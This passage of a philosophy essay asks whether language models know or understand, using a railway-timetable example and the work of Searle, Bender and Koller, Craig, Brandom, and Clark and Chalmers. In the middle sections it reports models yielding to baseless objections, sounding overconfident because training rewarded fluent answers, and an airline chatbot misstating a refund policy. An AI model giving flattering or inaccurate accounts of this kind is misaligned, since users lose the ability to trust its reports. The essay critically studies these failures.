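| Explain the fact in her own words | She tells a traveller that the train has to be off the line before the engineers start. |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Given only the closing time and the length of the journey, she works out that the 22:40 has to go. |
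| Infer a similar fact from a similar reason | If the line closed at 22:30, she would conclude that the last train had to leave by 21:45. |
| Give the reason when told the fact | Asked why the train is earlier, she mentions the closure. |
| Give a similar reason when told a similar fact | Told that the last train on this line must now leave by 21:45, she guesses that the closure has moved to 22:30. |

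Hills holds that a person who lacks any of these abilities does not understand why the fact is so, though she accepts that they come in degrees and that some cases may require more of them. The clerk can also say that the bus that meets the train at the terminus should come half an hour earlier, and that the last train in the other direction probably has to move too.

Someone can know the reason without having these abilities. In Hills's example, a person accepts on someone else's word that it is right to give to charity *because* we owe help to the very needy, but has only a vague idea of why that is a reason to give. A clerk could likewise tell every traveller "It's because of the engineers" without being able to infer anything from it.

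Christoph Kelp objects to accounts of this kind by imagining a being who knows everything but is entirely passive, drawing no inferences and making no predictions. He thinks such a being surely understands everything. The objection seems weak against Hills's account, because a being can have an ability that it never uses. If it could not work out that an earlier closure means an earlier train, one might doubt that it understood the timetable, however many facts it knew. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan object instead that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities, such as the ability to notice when a traffic light changes, so understanding requires nothing special in addition. But noticing a change and working out its consequences are different abilities, and the two clerks differ in the second.

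### Facts that people take on trust

The strong claim would rule out much ordinary knowledge. Most of the travellers whom the clerk tells about the 22:10 have never heard of the engineers, so they would not know when the train leaves if knowing that required understanding why. People also would not know their own blood group, or that it is raining, unless they could explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example, the arrival of the next train at 4:15, to show how easily knowledge can pass from one person to another. It contrasts this with Burnyeat's view that understanding does not pass on in the same way.

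A defender of the strong claim could accept all this and say that the travellers merely have true opinions. But a traveller who asked the clerk is in a better position than one who guessed correctly, and people already use the word "knowledge" for that difference. The strong claim therefore appears either to be false or to be about something other than what most people call knowledge.

The difference between knowing and understanding is probably a matter of degree. In Stephen Grimm's example, someone arrives late for a meeting and explains it with the word "traffic". The listener understands at once because she already knows how traffic delays people. A traveller who knows roughly how railways work would understand nearly as much from the word "engineers".

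Knowing a fact, even on trust, does seem to require one kind of understanding, that of the words used to state it. Like Dretske's visitor at the information booth, a traveller who can only repeat the clerk's words in a language she doesn't speak has not learned when the train leaves. Epistemologists who write about understanding usually leave this kind to philosophers of language, because one can take it for granted among people who share a language. But people dispute whether machines have it. If a language model does not understand the sentence "The last train leaves at 22:10", it seems no better placed to know when the train leaves than the traveller who repeats the sounds.

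### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, criticized programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A person asked whether he ate the hamburger will say that he did not, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer because they contained information about what normally happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories.

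Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out when others come in, and he identifies all of them by their shapes alone. Without his knowing it, the characters that come in are questions and those he hands out are answers, as good as a native speaker's. One can set out the argument in steps:

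1. If strong AI is right, whoever or whatever runs the right program understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
6. So no computer understands Chinese just because it runs the program.

Suppose the man in Searle's Chinese room wants to catch the last train, and one of the questions he receives is when it leaves. He hands out the characters for 22:10, which is correct, but he misses the train because he doesn't understand them.

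Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He argued that a program is not enough by itself, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. His argument also does not depend on how Schank's programs worked. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models fatally undermine the thought experiment. These models are very different from Schank's programs, but Searle allowed his opponents any formal program they liked. A person with enough paper and time could do a language model's arithmetic by hand, and would not learn Chinese by doing it.

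The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders accept that the man does not understand Chinese but argue that he is only one part of a larger system, along with the rules, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system does understand it. Searle asked them to imagine that the man memorises everything and does all the work in his head. The whole system would then be in him, so if he did not understand Chinese, neither would the system. Some critics answered that the man would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle thought the two would not be remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

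This is less decisive than it sounds, because a person can contain something with a property that she lacks herself, as a forty-year-old woman can have a twenty-year-old kidney. The man who has memorised the rules will give the time of the train if asked in Chinese, but will say he has no idea if asked in English. We would expect this if nothing in him understood Chinese, but also if something in him did and had no connection with the part that speaks English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reverse thought experiment by David Cole, in which each of his neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons wrongly find it absurd that together they could produce someone who understands English.

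Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that the system understands. This is fair, but in his own answer he simply insists that it doesn't. The thought experiment shows that part of a system can run a program without understanding what the program is about, but not that the whole system can.

According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world. If the computer were inside a robot with cameras and motors, and could see hamburgers and pick them up, its symbols would come to mean something. Searle answered that the man could be inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives would come from a camera, and some of those he hands out would move the robot's arms, but he would know nothing of this and would only have more symbols to shuffle. Searle added that the reply gives up strong AI's original claim, since it makes understanding depend on more than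 a program. He was right about that, but many people who were never committed to the original claim can accept the amended one, that a program understands if it has the right connections to the things its symbols are about.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on text lacks those connections. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

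The octopus handles small talk well. Then the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what his friend thinks. The octopus can reply that it is a great idea, as she used to in similar exchanges, but it could not build the catapult, because it does not know what a coconut or a rope is. Finally he writes that a bear is chasing him and asks how to defend himself with some sticks he has. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have nothing useful to offer.

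Their argument rests on two definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language itself, such as marks or sounds. Meaning is a relation between these expressions and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intentions, and M is the relation that pairs expressions with the intentions they convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intention from it. A text contains only expressions, so a system that learns from text alone never observes the intentions paired with them. On this view, it therefore cannot learn M.

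The bear is the weakest part of the story. The octopus has only overheard two people, whereas a language model's training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and people in danger, and current models give sensible advice. This counts against the prediction that a system that doesn't understand meaning must fail in an emergency. It doesn't weaken the argument about meaning, because Bender and Koller could say that the islander now gets useful words from a creature that still doesn't know what a bear is.

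Millière and Buckner survey several replies to the argument itself, one of which denies that meaning always needs a link to things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and suggest that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Text is full of evidence about such roles. This account is plausible for "justice" and even for much of what "timetable" means, but a role among other words seems to leave out part of what "coconut" means. Critics also ask whether a model makes the inferences that give a concept its role, or only reproduces the statistical traces those inferences leave in text.

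Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, like Koch, appeal to the causal theory of reference. On that theory, a traveller who has just heard of Larissa can refer to the town when she asks where it is, though she knows almost nothing about it. A model's words may refer in the same way, but this would do little to show that the model understands them, since the theory allows reference with so little knowledge. Emma Borg similarly argues that a model's sentences have ordinary meanings borrowed from the linguistic community, but that the model lacks the "original intentionality", or aboutness of its own, that conscious understanding would need.

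Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look instead at the later training on people's ratings, which tend to favour true answers. This training keeps the internal states that help the model describe the world correctly, which gives those states the function of representing the world and not just the next word. On this view the octopus differs from a modern chatbot because nobody corrected what it said about coconuts. But raters can reward only what seems true to them, so on a subject they know nothing about, such as a small station's timetable, the training would favour answers that sound right.

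Many current models also learn from pictures, and Bender and Koller accepted that other kinds of data could make a difference. A model that has processed millions of photographs of coconuts is no longer confined to linguistic expressions, which they call E. But Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that pictures are either necessary or sufficient for connecting a model's words to the world, and Searle would have called the pictures more symbols.

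### Are the right abilities enough?

Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Applied to Hills's list, this means a system understands why the train moved if it has the six abilities and they arise in a suitable way. The second condition excludes Ned Block's imaginary machine, which only looks up its answers. A suitable system has an internal organisation that reflects how the departure depends on the closure and the journey, and uses it to deal with cases nobody has prepared for it.

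Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, defends a conclusion of this kind without claiming that the models have experiences. He holds that human understanding mostly does not depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it requires only that information be available to many processes at once, which is also possible in a machine. He notes that people readily say a forklift lifts things, although lifting was once done only by humans and animals.

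The best support for functionalism comes from how people judge one another's understanding. A student who does badly in an exam withdraws her claim to understand the material because she could not solve the problems, and nobody then looks for some further ingredient of understanding that she might have had all along. A critic can answer that in people these abilities always come with other things, which a machine might lack, so an exam never needs to check for those separately.

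**Meaning for the system itself.** The octopus's signals mean something to the islander but perhaps nothing to the octopus. This missing meaning is the aboutness that Borg finds lacking, and it is close to what Dretske found missing from computers. A functionalist will ask what such meaning involves beyond using the signals in the right way. The answers tend either to describe more abilities or to appeal to experience or interests.

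**Experience.** Searle's later writings tie understanding to consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support the link. People often feel that they understand something, but the feeling is unreliable. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people think they understand how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are often badly wrong. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Anyone who holds that understanding requires experience must therefore mean something other than this feeling.

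It is unclear why understanding should require desires or a stake in being right. A person who misunderstands a timetable misses her train, and that matters to her, but a retired clerk who no longer cares about trains can still explain why the last one was rescheduled. If understanding did require desires, most systems built on language models would lack it on Patrick Butlin's account. He allows that some of these systems are agents, because they adjust what they do to reach a goal, but most get their goals from their designers and do not develop the integrated set of goals that he thinks desires require.

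None of these is as well supported as the abilities, but the first is hard to dismiss because the traveller who repeats sounds in a foreign language seems to lack it. The functionalist can answer that she cannot use the sounds to decide when to leave for the station, and that if she could use them in all the ways a speaker does, she would have learned that much of the language.

### What would change each side's mind

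A functionalist would accept a system's performance on new cases as evidence of understanding. One test is to tell the system that the line will close at 22:30 and check whether it reschedules the train and the bus and updates the advice to travellers. If it handles the original question but fails when the numbers or wording change, that is evidence against understanding. Success needs checking too, since the system may have encountered the problem before, so experiments on a model's internal workings also count as evidence. Beisbart mentions that one might say AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, understands how they fold. By Hills's standard this looks doubtful, because the program supplies a shape but no reason why the protein takes it.

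Bender and Koller would look at what the system learned from. Evidence that its training paired words with objects, actions or people's purposes would count in its favour, but fluent text alone would not.

Searle stipulated that the answers from the Chinese room are already perfect, so neither the improvement in machines' answers since 1980 nor their remaining mistakes could affect his argument. He would have wanted evidence that a machine duplicates whatever in the brain produces understanding, but he did not say what that is, so nobody can yet test for it. People who think that knowing requires experience also lack a test until there is an agreed way to detect experience. This does not refute either view, but it means that an experiment on a language model can change the minds only of people who already think that abilities matter.

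### Who understands the new departure time?

The printed timetable has none of the abilities Hills describes, and the database has hardly any. If an employee adds a column for reasons, a query will return "line closes 23:00" beside the departure time. But if the closure moved to 22:30, the database would still list a train at 22:10 unless a programmer had written a rule connecting departure times to the closure.

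The language model without retrieval still gives the wrong time, so it does not know when the train leaves. But it may be able to explain why night-time closures force railways to run their last trains earlier, and what happens to connecting buses. On a functionalist view, it could understand something about timetables in general while being wrong about this train. An experienced clerk just back from a month's holiday would be in the same position.

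A model with retrieval has the notice in its input. If it can also work out the consequences of a different closing time, a functionalist should say that it understands why the train's time changed and knows the new time at least as well as a traveller who took the clerk's word for it. Bender and Koller's argument applies to the model only if it learned from text alone. Searle would say that the model, like an adding machine, understands nothing.

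The clerk understands the change if she has followed the reasoning behind it. If she has read only the new time, she still knows when the last train leaves, and so do the travellers she tells. But she won't be able to tell them whether the bus at the other end will wait.

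## The view that knowing requires answering to other people for what one says

Some philosophers think a knower has to be somebody who can answer for what she says. If the clerk gives a traveller the wrong departure time, the traveller can ask her to explain herself, but a complaint about the timetable or the database would have to go to the railway. On this view, that difference bears on who knows when the train leaves.

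### What people need the word for

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the British philosopher Edward Craig asked what people need the concept of knowledge for, instead of trying to define it. *Epistemic Authority in Context* (Cassidy-Brinn, 2011) quotes his observation that every known language seems to have a comfortable equivalent of "know", which suggests that the word meets a very general need.

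Craig imagined a small community whose members cooperate, talk face to face and depend on one another for information. He called this the epistemic state of nature, though he did not mean a period of history. If a villager wants to find out whether a tiger is coming, the person at the top of a tree is worth asking. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list six marks of the good informant that such a community would look for. For a traveller asking about the last train, a good informant is:

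- as likely to be right as her needs require;
- honest;
- able to make her believe the answer;
- available here and now;
- understandable to her;
- recognisable to her as a good informant.

Craig offered these as the marks of a typical case and did not claim that every case has them all. They also depend on who is asking. A traveller who is happy to take a taxi can accept a less reliable informant than one who has no other way home. But people also recommend informants to strangers without knowing what the strangers have at stake. Craig thought that this raises the standard until "know" picks out someone who would be a good informant for anybody, however demanding. A demanding inquirer doesn't want to depend on luck, which would explain why we refuse to say that the traveller with the outdated timetable knew when the train would leave on the night of the signal fault.

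### Telling someone and giving something away

Craig tied knowledge to informants and denied that it belongs to mere sources of information. We can read a tree's age off its rings, but the tree has not told us anything. People can also be mere sources. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, which tells her that the afternoon was sunny. In another version, she overhears him from upstairs telling a companion that he forgot the sun cream. He is an informant for the companion but only a source for her. Both learn about the weather from the same words, so the difference can't lie in how reliable he is or in what he says.

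Craig thought that informants differ from mere sources of information in their relationship with the person asking. As MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, an informant can see why someone wants the information, and the two treat each other as people with a common purpose. Fricker adds that we trust informants but only rely on sources, where trusting someone to do something means relying on her to do it competently and for the right sorts of reason. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in one morning, they would be disappointed, but he would not have let them down. If a neighbour asked him the time and he read it off a watch he knew to be faulty, without warning her, he would have let her down and she could fairly resent it.

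A chatbot differs from a tree, which is only a source of information, because it replies to the question the traveller has asked. It can also fit its reply to the purpose behind the question. If she mentions that her play ends at ten, for example, it may point out that she will have only ten minutes to reach the station. If responding in these ways is what makes something an informant, many chatbots already qualify.

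If the distinction rests on a common purpose, the case is much harder to make. The clerk tells the traveller 22:10 because it is true and the traveller needs to know it. Whether anything similar explains the chatbot's answer depends on what its training favoured, and on whether a tendency produced by training can count as a reason. Craig also required belief, and held that someone who lacks the belief is at best a potential source. Albert, the quiz contestant who gave the right date but thought he was guessing, would be such a source, because a quizmaster familiar with his record could learn the date from his guess. For Craig, then, a chatbot without beliefs could be an excellent source but could not know anything.

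Craig explained the concept of knowledge by people's practical need to find others who will supply true beliefs. In a community that gets much of its information from machines, people also need a way to mark the good machines, and calling them knowers might meet that need. This gives some reason to extend the word to chatbots, but Craig's remarks about common purpose give a reason to withhold it, and he wrote before anyone had to choose between the two.

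### The parrot and the photocell

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a different reason for connecting knowledge with answering to others. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he argued that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons" as well as describing it. He explained this as the space of justifying and being able to justify what one says. A complete description of what happens in the clerk's brain as she says "22:10" could leave out whether she can defend her answer, just as a complete description of how a piece of wood moved across a board leaves out that the move was checkmate.

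Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), illustrated the point with a parrot. A trainer can teach it to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and an engineer can get the same result by wiring a photocell to a loudspeaker. Both may sort red things from other things as reliably as a person does. But the parrot commits itself to nothing by squawking, whereas a person who says "That's red" commits herself to the thing's being coloured and not green, and she is obliged to give a reason if someone asks why she thinks so.

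Brandom described knowledge in terms of commitments and entitlements. Suppose the clerk's colleague says that she knows the last train leaves at 22:10. In saying this, the colleague does three things:

1. He treats the clerk as committed to the claim.
2. He treats her as entitled to it.
3. He commits himself to the claim as well.

These correspond to the belief, justification and truth of the traditional analysis, but each is now something one person does in dealing with another. Entitlement often holds by default until somebody raises a doubt. A speaker can also pass a challenge on to her source. If a friend questions the time a traveller gives him, she can say that the clerk told her, and it is then up to the clerk to defend it. Brandom even allowed that a speaker who can't defend a claim, such as a clerk who has forgotten where she read the new time, may be entitled to it as long as the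 person crediting her with knowledge takes her to be reliable.

Unlike the parrot, a language model trained only on text cannot respond to red things, but it can produce the inferences the parrot lacks, such as that a red thing is coloured and not green. On Brandom's account, being unable to respond to red things doesn't rule out knowing that something is red, since a blind person can commit herself to a car's being red on someone else's word. It is harder to say whether the model's sentences commit it to anything.

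*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asks a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo. The model answers 3:47 PM. The user points out that it has no access to real-time data, and the model apologises and withdraws its answer. It could be giving up a commitment to which it wasn't entitled, or it could be a system that gives way to every objection. A better test is to challenge a correct, well-supported answer without offering any reason for doubt. A clerk with the notice in front of her will stand by 22:10, and a model that is committed to its answer should also stand by it.

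When a traveller challenges a model with retrieval, it can refer her to the railway's page, and the railway can answer the challenge. Without retrieval, the model's "22:40" comes from an unknown number of texts that nobody can now identify, so the model can't refer her to anyone who could answer for it. The model may still give a plausible reason, but only experiments can show whether that reason had anything to do with the answer.

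### Reasons without consequences

Some philosophers think that knowing requires answering to other people as well as giving reasons. According to Kusch and McKenna, Michael Williams ties mature human knowledge to an institution for marking "accountability, due diligence and liability to sanction". The mildest sanction is that people stop believing the speaker, and harsher ones include losing a job or paying damages.

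Users can stop believing a chatbot, and its developers can retrain it or take it out of service. Training makes certain outputs less likely in future, which one might call penalising errors, but it doesn't settle who owes a taxi to a traveller stranded by a wrong answer. A commitment also has to last longer than one conversation. If a traveller convinces a clerk that she has a departure time wrong, the clerk gives the next traveller the right time. A model with no memory of the first conversation may concede the error to the first traveller and then repeat it to the next. Developers can arrange for a system to detect and repair such errors, but that alone doesn't make anyone answerable for them.

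DeVilling proposes to judge the answers without settling what the machine is. He denies that language models have beliefs or intentions, but holds that people can still assess their outputs as knowledge claims. If a model with no access to tracking data says that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the output is an unjustified assertion, whatever is happening inside the model. He suggests comparing how confidently a claim is worded with how well the evidence supports it:

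Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

E stands for an expected, or average, value. A ratio near 1 means that the wording fits the evidence, and a much higher one means that the wording claims more than the evidence supports. A flat "The last train leaves at 22:40" from a model with no current timetable would score high. DeVilling admits that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to measure the denominator, so for now the ratio is a goal for developers.

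He blames the problem on training that rewards answers people like. He argues that human raters prefer fluent, confident answers to admissions of ignorance, so models learn to sound sure of everything. This would also deprive users of one of Craig's marks, because they could no longer recognise a good informant by her manner. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 of them right. If all 50 answers read "The answer is X", users can't tell which 15 to doubt. DeVilling gives examples but no new data. His claim that the ratings contain no information about truth also seems too strong, since raters notice at least some mistakes.

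The proposal is useful for criticising answers, but it leaves open whether a model can have commitments at all, which matters for whether it can know. DeVilling says that an assertion carries commitments and that a model owes its users honesty about how sure it is. Commitments and obligations normally belong to someone. If the model has no beliefs or intentions, it is not obvious that it can owe anything, and its output may only resemble an assertion.

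Robin Hill asks in *Communications of the ACM* who is testifying when a chatbot answers. It could be the chatbot, or all the people whose writing went into it. In the second case, a reply is evidence of what many people say on the subject. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, considers when a listener may believe a speaker. Reductionists say the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, such as a good record. Anti-reductionists say the listener may trust even a stranger if there is no reason for doubt. DuVall concludes that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that it is not a credible ordinary testifier on any of the main theories, so a belief based merely on its word is not justified.

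People could still learn from a machine that knows nothing. Fricker mentions Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who gives her pupils knowledge of evolution that she lacks herself, because she doesn't believe what she teaches. If the example is sound, we can't conclude that a chatbot knew the time just because a traveller learned it from the chatbot.

### Who pays when the answer is wrong?

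In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research try to describe the institutions that machine testimony would need. They define an epistemic AI agent as a system that can pursue goals, such as finding things out, without constant human input, and that actively shapes the information around it. Like DeVilling, they leave aside whether such systems form justified beliefs. They want an agent to supply an audit trail on request, including the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For a departure time, one such condition would be the railway issuing a new timetable.

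They also point out that a human expert's credibility depends partly on outside checks, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. For machines they propose credentials that identify an agent's owner and model version, public records of retracted outputs, and procedures for redress. Most of these measures make mistakes easier to trace and correct. Naming the owner also suggests that responsibility would fall on a person or a company.

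A Canadian tribunal reached that result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling concerned liability and does not establish what a chatbot knows, but it fits Fricker's account of group testimony, on which an institution can be an informant if its members jointly commit themselves to being trustworthy on a subject. If the railway ran a chatbot on those terms, it might be telling travellers the time through the chatbot, much as it does through a loudspeaker.

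### Castaways, spies and a powerful director

A castaway who finds a spring on an uninhabited island knows where the water is, though she has nobody to tell or answer to. Craig could reply that his story explains why we have the concept of knowledge, and that people who have the concept can apply it to someone who would be a good informant if a ship arrived. Sellars could say that she can still justify her belief, if only to herself. Neither reply helps much with animals. Hanson (2010) contrasts Craig's emphasis on inquiry and sharing information, which are distinctively human, with Hilary Kornblith's emphasis on what human and animal knowledge have in common. If a plover knows that a fox is near its nest, knowing does not require taking part in any practice of giving reasons.

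Some people know things but won't tell anyone. MacBain replies on Craig's behalf that an informant's channels of communication *should* be open, even if they are not. This reply works for a clerk who refuses to speak to travellers, but not for a spy, who may have a duty to keep quiet and still knows her secrets.

Powerful people raise a similar difficulty. A railway director whom nobody dares to contradict or dismiss might move the last train to 22:10 and decline to explain. He surely knows when it leaves, so someone can know something without actually being liable to sanction. A defender could say that the director is still answerable because people would be right to blame him if he lied, whether or not they dared to. But the defender must then explain what makes someone a fit target for blame. The natural answer is that he believes things, understands what he is saying and could have said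 otherwise, but other views of knowledge already require belief and understanding.

The castaway and the director pose a problem for this view. If knowing requires only that a knower *could* give reasons, both of them can count as knowers, but a language model that defends its answers well may have to count too. If knowing requires bearing the consequences of error, the model doesn't count, but neither do the castaway and the director. The weaker requirement seems much more plausible as an account of knowledge. The stronger one describes a person others can hold to her word, which is worth having but is something other than knowledge.

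Jonathan Dancy's objection to Craig, which MacBain reports, suggests why answering for what one says is easily mistaken for part of knowing. A sick person wants a doctor she can recognise as one, but being recognisable is not part of being a doctor. Similarly, we may want informants who answer for their mistakes, even if doing so is not part of knowing. If so, the view describes when we credit people with knowledge rather than what knowledge is.

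Cassidy-Brinn softens this contrast with a comparison. A mushroom's effect on someone who eats it depends on chemistry, but which mushrooms count as dangerous also depends on human needs, since almost any mushroom would be harmful in large enough amounts. Perhaps the facts about clerks and machines are likewise fixed, while our needs determine which of them count as knowing. Lossau, in *Knowledge as a Social Kind*, goes further, arguing that knowledge is a quality standard for sharing and storing information, which makes it a social kind similar in important ways to money.

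The analogy with money has limits. If everybody accepts a banknote as money, their acceptance largely makes it money. But if everybody at the station wrongly accepts that the last train leaves at 22:40, their agreement doesn't give them knowledge. People can also fail to recognise knowledge that a speaker has. Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Frápolli and Navarro (2021), in *I am large, I contain multitudes*, treat her work on this as complementary to Brandom's account of knowledge. If travellers disbelieve the clerk because of her accent, they do her an injustice because she knows when the train leaves. An account on which their disbelief deprived her of that knowledge would have trouble explaining their mistake.

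### Who answers for the departure time?

On this view, the printed timetable is a source of information and cannot know anything. But the railway put it up to tell passengers when trains leave, so a traveller who reads it may be dealing with an informant, the railway. She can blame the railway for leaving the old sheet on the wall.

The database is in much the same position. If a query returns the wrong time, someone can ask the employee who made the entry to explain it, but no one can ask the database. Lossau's standard covers storing information as well as sharing it, so it might still apply to the database's contents. But that would make the entry a well-kept record without making the database a knower.

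The language model without retrieval still gives the old time. Even when that time was right, nobody took responsibility for the answer. The developers released the model, but they had probably never heard of the train.

With retrieval, the model comes closest to being an informant. It answers the traveller's question, can cite the railway's page, and may defend its answer of 22:10 against a baseless objection. People who think knowing requires only the ability to give reasons could credit the model with knowledge, if they also accept that it can make commitments. Anyone who thinks a knower must bear the consequences of what it says would instead hold the railway, or whoever runs the system, responsible.

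The clerk knows on either version of the view, because if she is wrong, she can expect a complaint from the traveller who was stranded overnight.

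## Does updating a record amount to changing a belief?

When the railway moved the last train from 22:40 to 22:10, an employee edited one cell of a table, and nothing else in the database changed. A traveller who hears about the new time revises more than the departure time. If she lives 20 minutes from the station, she will leave home by 21:50 instead of 22:20. She will also tell a friend who plans to take the 22:40 that the train now leaves at 22:10.

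Most accounts of knowledge require belief, so it matters whether replacing a stored time can amount to changing a belief. The obvious difference is that a believer also revises what follows from the change, though imperfectly. The clerk might spend a week telling travellers about a bus connection that no longer exists. But once somebody mentions the bus, she can see that the new departure time affects it, whereas the database needs a separate instruction. A believer therefore need not revise everything at once, but a change in one belief should tend to lead to changes in others without someone making each one by hand.

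### Otto and his notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the best-known argument that a written record can be one of a person's beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

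Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, although the difference between them is in their notebooks.

Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

1. He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
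2. The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth criterion, since people may be able to acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. They also leave open whether Otto would believe a false address that someone else had slipped into the notebook.

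Several objections point to differences between Otto and Inga. A thief could take the notebook, and Otto showers without it, but Inga's memory is also unavailable when she is asleep or drunk. Otto retrieves information more slowly, but so does someone whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and she still has beliefs. Another objection is that Otto has to *look* at his entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes the notebook is outside the system that does the believing, which is the point in dispute. Other critics say that ink marks mean something only because people read them, whereas brain states have content of their own. Dretske made much the same point about the blue on a map. This objection is harder to dismiss than the others because it would apply however easily Otto could reach the information.

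A sceptic could also say that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street once he has looked. Clark and Chalmers think this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls their claim about beliefs more contentious than their earlier claim that a tool such as a calculator can be part of someone's cognitive processing.

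A language model with retrieval can have some of Otto's four features. If the software fetches a current timetable whenever someone asks about trains, the page is as constant for the system as the notebook is for Otto. If the model often answers without searching, the page is more like a guidebook Otto consulted once, and Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to call its contents a standing belief. The page also lacks the fourth feature, because the railway wrote it and the system never endorsed it. A memory file comes closer to having that feature, since the system itself wrote the note about the new time, although people will disagree about whether it did so consciously.

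However, Otto already has beliefs, and he wants to see an exhibition. His case shows at most where a believer's beliefs can be located, not that attaching a notebook to something without beliefs would produce a believer.

Correcting an entry in a notebook does not update the entries that depend on it either. Suppose Otto has written on one page that the last train leaves at 22:40, and on another that he must leave the café at 22:15 to catch it. If he corrects only the first page, he may follow the second and miss the train. On Clark and Chalmers's view, he has changed one belief but not the other that depends on it. Whether an entry is a belief is therefore partly separate from whether the system revises what follows from it.

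### Conditions for belief inside a model

Retrieved pages are outside the network, but a model might also have beliefs in its weights and internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why these are hard to find by the usual methods. An experimenter can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which bet she takes. This test may not work on a model, which cannot spend the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model, which they cannot do with a brain.

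They therefore recommend using probes. A probe is a small separate program that receives the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence, and tries to work out from this whether the model treats the sentence as true. The danger is that the probe picks up something else, such as how often people write sentences of that kind. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling what it finds belief-like:

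- Accuracy: the internal state tends to mark true claims as true.
- Coherence: the markings fit together logically, so that the model does not mark both "The last train leaves at 22:10" and its denial as true.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state does this for different subjects, for trains as well as chemistry.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

A representation can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree. The railway's database meets some of them. Its entry is accurate and the software uses it, but the software cannot mark the entry as true rather than merely stored. The database may also lack coherence, since the bus table may still assume the old time.

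Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the complaint that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They say the complaint confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, yet people ended up tracking the truth about many things. They still accept that perhaps no model meets the four requirements.

### Five definitions and a platypus

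Whether a model knows something can depend on how much else a belief requires. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophers for language models. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate the definitions from 1 to 5. The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

| Definition | What a model needs in order to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
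|---|---|---|---|
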